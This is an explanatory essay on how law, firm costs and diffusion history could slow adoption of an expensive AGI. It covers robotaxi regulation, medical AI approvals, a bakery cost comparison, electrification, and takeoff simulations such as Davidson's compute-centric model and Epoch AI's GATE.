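Driverless taxis come closer than radiology to showing whether the law would hold back an AI that did a whole job. The cars need nobody inside them, whereas no AI has existed that could do all of a radiologist's work. Waymo, the American leader, had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and about 2,500 that November. It served 10 cities in June 2026 and 14 by September, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

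Waymo's researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The company did the study itself, and serious crashes are so rare that the estimate has a wide margin of error. The study can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, since American drivers have only about one fatal accident for every 80 million miles. The miles were also driven on ordinary streets, so the results may not apply to freeways.

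On November 17, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the stoppage to its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company then stopped freeway driving throughout the country. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

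The order restricts only the part of the job that the regulator considered dangerous, and it left Waymo's city service running. A broader order can end a company's business. In October 2023 the same department suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on driverless taxis fourteen months later.

In other cases, people object to AI because of job losses. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's absence from the city to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Sayers (2026), in *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*, expects it to stay out for some time. New York state law has long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, so opponents only need to block changes to that law to keep Waymo out.

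This spring, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a planned provision in its economic development bill that would have let companies like Waymo operate driverless cars. It did so after a union representing more than 70,000 drivers for ride-hailing apps objected, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. The union had no contract that limited automation, but its members were numerous, lived in the state and could vote.

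These bans have slowed Waymo less than one might expect, because the company has expanded where the law already allowed it to operate. New York City and Massachusetts together have less than 5 percent of the American population, though a larger share of the country's taxi rides. If most large cities copied New York, Waymo would run out of places to expand, but until then it can gather evidence and customers elsewhere.

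### Where AI may act alone

Regulators have let AI make some medical decisions by itself for years. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It can be used only on adults not already diagnosed with the disease, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. The company that sells it promises to pay damages if a clinic follows the instructions and the software still gets the answer wrong, which removes the insurance problem that keeps other software out.

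The Next Web reports that Britain's National Health Service uses an AI physiotherapist, made by Flok Health, that works without supervision. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software works alone.

Permission for more general systems has come slowly. The Congressional Research Service reported in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The FDA has since asked for comments on how it should regulate such devices.

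The difficulty would be greater with an AGI, because the FDA clears a device for a stated use, and a system that can do everything a doctor does has thousands of uses. Clearing them one at a time might take decades. Some people have suggested treating such a system more like a doctor, with something closer to a licence than to product approval. A single licence could allow it to work across a whole profession at once.

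In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. Utah allows mental-health chatbots as long as they tell users they aren't human.

Such bans are easier to enforce in clinics than in private conversations, since someone in Chicago can describe their anxiety to a general chatbot without any therapist knowing. The law can still keep AI out of services that depend on an official act, such as a diagnosis that an insurer will pay for. But therapists would lose work despite the ban if people found chatbots good enough and stopped wanting those services.

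Most American states forbid anyone without a law licence from representing a client or giving legal advice on a particular case, and software can't get a licence. England and Wales reserve fewer tasks for lawyers. In May 2025 the solicitors' regulator there approved Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The client approves each step, and human solicitors are responsible for the firm's work.

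The places that let AI act alone have therefore mostly started with routine cases in which somebody has agreed to pay for mistakes. Renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets is much less risky than choosing a treatment for cancer. A country could move from renewals to cancer treatment in small steps as evidence built up, but the later steps would need stronger evidence because more could go wrong.

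### Europe postpones its duties for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act is an example of rules being loosened before they take effect. The Act classes AI as high-risk when, for example, employers use it to choose staff or it is part of a medical device. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The duties for uses such as hiring were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products a year later.

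On July 27, six days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed the deadlines to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. European officials had worried that the rules would make companies less competitive, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

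This is modest evidence that rules get relaxed. The amendment postponed some of the duties by 16 months and others by 12, but left most of them in place. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The high-risk duties don't forbid employers to replace people with AI. A company could meet them by having a few people oversee many copies of an AI, although the cost would fall hardest on small firms.

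American medical rules have also loosened a little. A developer that retrained its software used to need new clearance for most significant changes. Since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, the law has allowed developers to get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The Food and Drug Administration has recently relaxed its guidance on some low-risk software.

### Fear against profit

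Nobody knows whether governments would restrict an AGI more strictly than they restrict today's AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30 percent chance that regulation would derail AGI by 2043, and they expected fear for jobs to produce many new rules. The drivers' win in Massachusetts supports that view, since it came before driverless taxis had begun to take their work.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, expect the potential profit from AI to outweigh legal restrictions in most cases. *Explosive growth from AI automation* lists three kinds of restriction: limits on large training runs, bans on particular uses, and copyright rules that keep developers from their data. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that all three might delay AI, but that AI able to replace most workers might multiply output many times over. A country that restricted it would therefore give up enormous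 wealth, they argue, and its military rivals might not restrict it.

Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power. Countries could give up nuclear power at a modest cost because they had other ways to make electricity. Many governments signed treaties to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but several more countries built them anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth.

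From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers still took out machines, blueprints and workers, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology from others. But England used the machines freely itself, so its experience is little help in judging whether a country can keep a technology out of its own courtrooms, where judges would notice it.

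The same distinction affects an argument about enforcement that Besiroglu made in 2023. He estimated that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60 percent a year, so a training run that costs $100 million would cost about $10,000 ten years later. A government that wanted to stop people training such models would eventually have to watch almost everybody with a computer. A rule that a licensed doctor must sign every prescription doesn't get harder to enforce in this way, because pharmacies can refuse unsigned prescriptions.

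*The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, is a debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy. They discuss whether an AI that can do most or all human tasks would raise economic growth to at least ten times its usual rate, or about 20 percent a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave this a 65 percent chance and Clancy 10 to 20 percent.

Clancy expects many small obstacles to each slow some part of the economy, but he doesn't expect any one law to stop AI. Car makers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, new drugs need clinical trials, and plumbers and hairdressers need licences. He thinks governments would probably update the rules to suit AGI, but democracies do this slowly. By the time they finished, the best-protected industries might make up much of the economy, as in Baumol's account.

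Besiroglu replied that the profits from replacing most labour would weaken such rules over time. He also suggested that the owners of AI might come to write the rules, because workers' political influence rests partly on their ability to strike, and they would lose that power if AI could do their jobs.

Clancy answered that this argument assumes AI will already be powerful enough to change politics. If other obstacles kept it from becoming that powerful, its owners would lack the money and influence to remove the legal obstacles. This objection is especially fair for an expensive AGI, because an AI that costs $2,500 an hour would be profitable for only a few kinds of work, and most industries would have no reason to lobby for it.

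By the end of the debate, Besiroglu thought any probability between 25 and 75 percent was reasonable. In the short summary *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy still considered somewhat faster growth likely and 20 percent a year unlikely. When Dwarkesh interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025, they were still convinced of explosive growth, although they did not expect it soon. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a financial stake in the answer.

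Events since 2023 partly support both sides. Organised workers kept driverless taxis out of some places, as the pessimists would expect, but the taxis spread to more than a dozen cities elsewhere. Europe delayed its rules for fear of falling behind other countries, which fits Besiroglu's argument about rivalry. None of these events involved gains on the scale he had in mind, so his main claim remains untested.

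### From one occupation to all of them

Radiology and taxi driving are famous cases of automation partly because people have resisted it. Machines have taken over other work with little protest. Works in Progress notes that machines make 94 percent of the decisions about which posts to remove on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram. No law requires a licence for that work. A list of occupations that attracted regulators' attention will therefore exaggerate how much the law protects the average job.

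The cases also involve one occupation at a time. When a city admits driverless taxis, drivers who lose work can look for other jobs, and almost everyone else gets cheaper rides. An AGI could threaten accountants, nurses and drivers in the same few years. Far more voters would then want protection, and fewer of them would have other work to go to. The same voters would gain from cheaper medicine and legal advice, and these cases don't show whether they would care more about lower prices or their jobs.

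International competition would put more pressure on rules about work that can be done abroad than on rules about local, physical services. A British company can send its bookkeeping to a country that lets AI do it, but a patient in Leeds can't easily have a hip replaced by a robot in Singapore. Rules about local services could therefore survive even if other countries dropped theirs.

Past rules have lasted from a few years to several decades. The first approval of an AI to diagnose eye disease on its own came eight years before the first approval of one to clear mammograms on its own. Medicare took seventeen years to stop paying extra for software that did not help find more cancers. England kept its machinery bans for about sixty years. AGI might shorten these periods by producing better evidence and increasing the losses from delay, though legislatures would still need to debate and vote.

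Laws restricting AGI could be easier to pass while it is expensive. If an AGI cost more than the people it might replace, few employers would fight a ban on using it in their jobs, because the ban would cost them nothing. The AGI would also run in a few large data centres, where inspectors could find it. Once it became cheaper than human workers, employers would have reason to oppose the ban, but they would then have to persuade a legislature to repeal it over the objections of the workers it protected.

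## Adoption inside firms: cost studies and the history of earlier technologies

Even where the law allows a business to replace workers with an AI, someone first has to connect the AI to the company's records and teach it how the company works, and then check what it produces. For a small employer, this work can cost far more than inference.

### Pricing a custom system

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how much work would be cheaper for American firms to automate than to leave to workers. They chose computer vision, software that recognises things in images, because its costs were better understood than those of other AI. They picked 414 visual tasks, such as spotting faults on an assembly line, from a government catalogue of occupations. They then asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect more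 example images. They got about nine answers per task.

In their model, a firm takes an existing image model and trains it further until it does the task as well as an employee. Engineers cost $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year afterwards. Both figures come from a single case study of a forecasting project. Images and training are an additional cost, which rises steeply with the required accuracy. The firm adopts the system if it costs less over five years than the people who do the task.

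Visual tasks made up 1.6 percent of pay in American businesses, and automation would have paid off for only 23 percent of that. Most firms are too small to spread the cost. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. With free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, the share worth automating would have risen from 23 to 49 percent. If one system could have served the whole country, the share would have risen to 88 percent.

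The 23 percent figure describes 2023, when recognising a company's own products usually meant training a custom model. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace custom ones, because firms keep many of their images private. General models have improved much since then, and many simple visual tasks no longer need special training. Another of their findings, which should hold for longer, is that each further increase in the share of work worth automating requires system costs to fall by another large factor, because the remaining tasks take a few minutes a day in small firms.

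### Automating part of a task

A March 2026 study by an overlapping team gives firms a third choice besides automating a task or leaving it alone. In Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and people do whatever the AI can't. The yearly cost of a task is

wages × (1 − *v* × *r*) + cost of the AI

where *v* is the visual share of the task and *r* is the share of that visual labour the AI saves. A more accurate AI raises *r* but costs more. Suppose inspectors who only look at photographs cost a firm $1 million a year. An AI that saves 80 percent of their work costs $100,000, and one that saves all of it costs $400,000. The total is $300,000 with the cheaper AI and $400,000 with the better one, so the firm keeps a fifth of its inspectors.

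Li and colleagues trained an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories to find out how fast the cost rises. When the model only had to tell two categories apart, a small system saved 80 percent of the labour, and a larger one, with four times as much data and a model twenty times the size, saved 91 percent. With 500 categories, the two systems saved 35 and 75 percent.

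For firms that build their own systems, automation would save 10.8 percent of the pay for visual work, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23 percent, because it includes only the labour saved and is based on new cost estimates. If one system served the whole economy, automation would save 99.6 percent of the pay for visual work, which is less than 4 percent of all American pay.

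Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, but their figures support this only for firms that build their own systems. When everyone shares a system, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percent. An AGI sold over the internet would be much more like the shared system, at least for work that doesn't depend on a firm's private knowledge.

### A bakery with almost free inference

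Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. That time costs the bakery $14,400 a year. The middle column of the table uses the study's lowest engineering costs. The right-hand column uses invented figures for a general AI that works with an ordinary camera and needs no special training.

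| Yearly cost | Custom system | General AI with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $240 | $240 |
| Set-up, spread over five years | $33,000 | $2,000 |
| Upkeep and integration | $122,840 | $3,000 |
| Bakers' time spent rechecking | Not counted | $4,800 |
| Bad batches the AI lets through | Not counted | $5,000 |
| Total | $156,080 | $15,040 |
| Wages saved | $14,400 | $14,400 |

The general AI costs a tenth as much as the custom system, but the bakery still loses $640 a year by using it. Free inference would cut the loss to $400. The AI would be worth using only if it needed less rechecking or made fewer mistakes.

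*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general rule. A firm should give a task to an AI when the AI would cost less than a person, counting a share of the set-up cost, the running cost and an allowance for risks. The bakery table leaves out the risks of human workers, who make mistakes, fall ill and resign. If the bakers missed $1,000 worth of bad flour a year that the AI would catch, the AI would be slightly cheaper.

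Most of the cost of set-up and upkeep is engineers' pay. An AGI could do that engineering too, so these costs would fall as its price fell. But while it cost $2,500 an hour, firms would still hire human engineers to install it.

### Work that is hard to check

Checking may be the hardest of these costs to reduce. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They sort work into four zones, shown here with illustrative examples.

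| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial": matching invoices to payments | "Runaway risk": a pension fund's thirty-year plan |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan": restoring a violin | "Pure tacit": choosing a future head teacher |

They expect pay to fall towards the cost of computing for any work that can be measured, however prestigious. Pay would hold up for people who can judge results or take responsibility for them. Such people could also become scarcer, because juniors learn judgement by doing the routine work that AI takes over first. AI's early success with chat, images and short pieces of code fits the argument, since a person can check such output in seconds.

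Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI work creates false confidence, because AI systems tend to miss the same errors. They also expect competition to push firms into using AI whose work nobody has checked. If they are right about that, a shortage of checkers would lower the quality of AI work more than it would slow the spread of AI.

People already rely on experts whose work they can't check. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, so they go by qualifications and past results. An AGI could build up a track record quickly because every copy would add to it, but results on easy cases are weak evidence of how well it would handle hard ones.

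Human verification would also leave room for fast growth in work that is much quicker to check than to do. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a workforce that only checked could handle ten times its present output. Reaching that level over twenty years would mean growth of about 12 percent a year. There would be little room for growth in work that takes nearly as long to check as to do.

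### Bills that rose while prices fell

Employers were spending more on AI in 2026 even though tokens had become cheaper and their value remained hard to judge. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the price of a token had fallen more than 90 percent since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450 percent. At half the price and 5.5 times the volume, the bill is 2.75 times as large.

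In 1865, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Companies similarly gave their AI agents longer tasks and moved to newer models instead of keeping the savings from cheaper AI. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month.

Some of this demand was artificial. In the spring, Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded staff for using tokens, and other technology companies treated heavy use as a sign of a good employee. By July, employers' costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*.

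SemiAnalysis considers the stories of ruined budgets overblown, because the heaviest-spending tenth of customers provide most of the AI companies' revenue and seemed unlikely to cut back this year. 龙's *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实* reports that most of the more than 50 firms SemiAnalysis spoke to had set limits, from $250 a month per person at an aerospace manufacturer to around $2,000 at the payments company Stripe. One airline ties the budget to expected revenue, so a project that should bring in $10 million may spend $1 million in total, including tokens.

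The heaviest spenders on AI cut back in August, at least briefly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* draws on payments by American businesses that use Ramp's company cards and bill-payment service. The top 1 percent of firms spent $7,205 per employee that month, down 9.7 percent from July. Ramp notes that the group is small and that many engineers take August off. The average price these businesses paid for a million tokens also fell, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September.

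That 41 percent fall reflects both price cuts and customers choosing simpler models, so it overstates how much cheaper a given ability became. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that companies were setting defaults that steered employees away from the best models. Companies would probably do the same with an expensive AGI.

### Forty years from power station to productivity

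Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply more than half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an essay about why computers had done so little for productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so the machines had to stand near it, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. The first factories to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. They saved some fuel but worked much as before.

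The large gains from electricity came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required a new factory, and the old ones were still usable for years. Electricity was also expensive at first, and few architects and engineers knew how to design for it. Growing industries electrified earliest because they were building new factories anyway.

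Productivity in American manufacturing, or output per unit of labour and capital together, barely grew in the 1910s and then grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s. David linked roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. The link is statistical, and other improvements, such as the assembly line, spread through factories in the same years.

Other technologies have also spread slowly. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies arrived faster. The study measured when a technology reached a country, so it doesn't show how long firms took to reorganise around it.

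A technology can spread slowly even when people adopt it as soon as it pays. Tractors took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace horses on American farms. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) found that farmers switched at about the time it became profitable. Early tractors were poor, and farm labour was too cheap for the switch to pay until wages rose. By that account, an expensive AGI would spread slowly because using it would often be unprofitable at first, and a fall in its price would be enough to speed up adoption.

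### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Better models speed up the first, but companies still have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and learn where the AI fails, and they have to move cautiously in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

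They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The main reply is that firms need to reorganise much less for an AI that can do a whole job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". Like a new employee, it would read the company's old messages and documents, use the same software and ask colleagues for help. Firms that had not adapted to weaker AI could then start using it quickly.

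The bakery shows why doing the whole job matters. Set-up and upkeep cost $155,840 a year, which is far more than the $14,400 cost of the task but less than the $240,000 cost of all five bakers. An AGI that replaced all of them would save money if it cost less than $8.42 an hour, including its robot body. With 500 bakers and the same set-up and upkeep costs, that limit would rise to $23.84, almost the full wage of $24. Large employers would therefore switch while the AGI was still too expensive for small ones.

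An AGI that takes over a human job resembles the big electric motor that replaced a factory's steam engine. The firm saves the difference between the wage and the AGI's cost, and everything else stays the same. Further gains would come from arranging the work differently, for example by having a thousand copies review every contract overnight. That may also require new companies, which have no old procedures to protect. Such companies would be easy to start if AGI were cheap, but at $2,500 an hour few founders could afford to staff them with it.

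### What firms have done so far

Firms have started paying for AI much faster than factories installed electric motors. TechInformed reports that 56 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in July 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. Ramp's customers use more technology than the average firm, so the national share is probably lower.

Most firms still use very little AI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* puts monthly spending at $611 per employee among the top 10 percent of firms and $11.38 at the median firm, or about one cheap subscription for every two employees. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having AI and depending on it. But the top 1 percent spend at an annual rate of about $86,000 per employee, which suggests some firms can change quickly.

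龙 reports that more than 70 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from programming. People who expect fast adoption and people who expect slow adoption can both cite this figure. Programmers can install the tools themselves and test much of the output automatically, and AI has spread more slowly in work where set-up and checking are not so easy.

The gains from AI are hard to find in company accounts. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that from 2016 to 2025, large American companies that used AI more did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. Struggling companies may have been more eager to try it, which would hide a benefit, and the period ends before the agents of 2026. Revenue also excludes what customers gain without paying. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by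 early 2026, up 54 percent from a year earlier, and most of the tools were free or nearly free.

AI may already be affecting wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of what people ask Anthropic's models to do. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that used AI most, but there was no detectable change in employment. The effect on wages was larger for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners. An expensive AGI would be expected to undercut top earners first, but today's AI costs so little compared with almost any wage that its price has little influence on whose work it affects.

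New graduates seem to have fared worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. This fits Catalini and colleagues' concern about juniors, though employers also tend to cut entry-level hiring first when they are cautious for other reasons.

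*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which gives the largest number. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report suggests AI only as a possible cause.

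The timing is a reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. It began five months after ChatGPT came out, when AI could finish very little office work by itself. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and technology companies were reversing a hiring boom from the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. AI could still account for a growing part of the gap. If so, hiring should have weakened most in 2026 and in the jobs where agents improved most, even at firms that borrow little.

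## Simulations, and whether an expensive AGI would make itself cheaper

Hanson's and Restrepo's models take the growth of computing as given. But an AGI that raised output would give investors more money for chips, and one that did research could improve both chips and software. Forecasters use simulations to follow these effects because each year's results change the next year's inputs.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

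Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how much time would pass between AI that could readily take over 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that could readily take over all of it. These shares are measured by the work's economic value in 2020. Cognitive work includes the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's judgement about a leak. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. The world must also have enough chips to run AI in place of the people who do this work.

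The model uses a quantity called effective compute, which adjusts the computing used in training for the quality of the software. If better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with half the operations, each operation counts double. Then

effective compute in the largest training run = software × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson guesses that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AGI would take 10³⁶ operations and training an AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work would take 10³². The gap is a factor of 10,000, though he considers any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible.

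As AI improves, it does more of the research on software and chips, so both improve faster. It also does more of the ordinary work in the economy, which raises output and so the money available for training. Once AI can do about 6 percent of cognitive work, investors recognize its value and spend much more.

| Version of the model | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
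| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, AI helps with research and production | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied assumptions | 3 |

In the middle 80 percent of runs, the wait was between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for AI that could take over all cognitive work was 2043.

The simple calculation assumes that effective compute grows about threefold a year, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has recently grown about tenfold a year. They attribute 1.5-fold growth to hardware, 2.5-fold to spending and 3-fold to software. At that rate, developers would cross the gap in 4 years without any help from AI. If limits on wafers and money held the growth of physical compute to 1.8-fold a year, crossing it would take only 1.5 years longer, because software would provide most of the remaining growth.

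Davidson also found that a shortage of chips to run the AI is rarely the obstacle. A training run of 10³⁶ operations that lasts four months needs chips that do the equivalent of 10²⁹ operations a second. If each copy of the AGI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same chips can run ten trillion copies after training.

This result depends on how much training an AGI needs. If 10²⁸ operations were enough, the same calculation would give only 100,000 copies, which Davidson accepts might be too few to speed up research much. An expensive AGI would probably also start with few copies. Davidson notes that developers could give a model a tenth of the training and compensate by using a hundred times as much computing each time they run it. Including this option brings AGI forward by about five years in his model, but each copy costs far more to run.

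The model includes price and quantity, since both depend on computing, but leaves out permission. It also assumes that AI is used as soon as it is developed and that people move to new jobs without delay. To allow for such delays, Davidson used his own judgement to lengthen his estimates by about 30 percent. In the median results, world output doubles every 0.7 years by the last year before full automation, which he says is unrealistic because the model omits these delays.

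### A planner who decides how much to invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an interactive simulation that addresses similar questions but calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in machines, chips and research, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. More computing allows larger training runs and more AI workers, which raise output and leave more to invest.

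GATE can represent an AGI that is expensive because its developer trained it too little. For any task that AI can do,

computing per AI worker = minimum × (training the task needs / training the best model has had)ᵐ

where *m* is between 1 and 2, and the part in brackets never falls below 1. Suppose the minimum costs $25 an hour, *m* is 2, and the best model has had a tenth of the training it needs. An AI worker then costs $2,500 an hour. If effective compute in the largest training run grows tenfold a year, the cost falls to $25 a year later. An AGI that was expensive for this reason wouldn't stay expensive for long. If the minimum itself cost $2,500, more training would not help, and the price would fall only as chips and software improved.

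Adding chips quickly is expensive in GATE, because suppliers have to expand too. The cost of a year's new chips is

value of existing chips × ((1 + *a* × *g*)ˣ − 1) / (*x* × *a*)

where *g* is the year's additions as a fraction of existing chips, *a* is the strength of the friction, and *x* determines how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of *x* above 2. With *a* at 1, *x* at 3 and existing chips worth $1 trillion, adding half as many again costs $0.8 trillion instead of $0.5 trillion. Doubling the number costs $2.3 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and quadrupling it costs $21 trillion instead of $3 trillion. The planner therefore spreads purchases over several years, even when each additional AI worker would be very useful.

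Users can add other kinds of friction. The planner can be unsure whether AI will ever do all tasks, which reduces early investment. The planner can also undervalue research, much as a company does when competitors can copy its discoveries. Users can also choose whether workers who lose their jobs to AI move freely to other tasks or can't move at all. If AI did unlimited amounts of half of all tasks and the elasticity between tasks was 0.5, the total amount of work would quadruple if workers moved freely and double if they couldn't move.

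In GATE, as AI takes over the last tasks, investors can buy more labour just as they buy more machines. Growth then depends on how fast they can add chips and machines. The growth rate depends on the user's settings, so GATE is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting dates.

GATE also has no laws restricting AI. Its planner never charges a monopoly price or bids for chips, so GATE includes the amount of computing an AI worker uses but not the market prices employers would pay. In the model, research increases only with spending, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. If an AGI did the research itself, the AGI's cost could fall faster than in the model.

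### How a costly AGI could pay for research

An AGI that cost $2,500 an hour would be no use to a bakery, but its developer might still find it worth using.

1. The developer gives the AGI work that is worth more than $2,500 an hour. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, cutting its computing needs by a tenth would save about $4 billion a year. That would pay for 1.6 million hours of the AGI's work.
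2. The AGI finds such a saving, such as a way to reach the same answers with fewer tokens. The developer can use it on every chip it already has.
3. An hour of the AGI's work now costs less, so the same chips can run more copies and do more research.
4. Some copies design better chips. These are useful only once factories have made them, so the gains come later.
5. As the price falls, the AGI becomes worth using for more ordinary jobs, and its earnings there pay for more chips.

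Legal limits would hardly slow the first four steps. Davidson expects AI research and chip production to adopt AI quickly because they don't deal with the public and so face fewer rules and fewer distrustful customers.

The loop can still slow down as ideas get harder to find. Davidson roughly estimates from past data that software efficiency doubles 1.25 times whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time total research doubles, the chips can run 2.4 times as many researchers, while the next doubling takes twice as much work. The next doubling therefore takes about 16 percent less time than the last, and progress keeps speeding up. If efficiency doubled only 0.75 times, each doubling would take 19 percent longer than the one before.

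Davidson thinks it more likely than not that software progress would keep speeding up even without more chips. But his estimate is based on research by people who had growing amounts of computing power to test their ideas.

### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea for a better AI model will work until they train a model with it. These experiments need chips, and so would AIs doing the research. Davidson's model accounts for experiments by treating computing as a separate, essential input to research.

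Suppose a laboratory's progress depends equally on thinking and on experiments, with an elasticity of one half, and both are at 1 today. Its pace is

1 / (0.5 / thinking + 0.5 / experiments)

| Situation | Thinking | Experiments | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AGIs do ten times as much thinking, on extra chips | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| The AGIs take half the chips used for experiments | 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
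| The same, but experiments use computing 2.3 times as efficiently | 10 | 1.15 | 2.1 |

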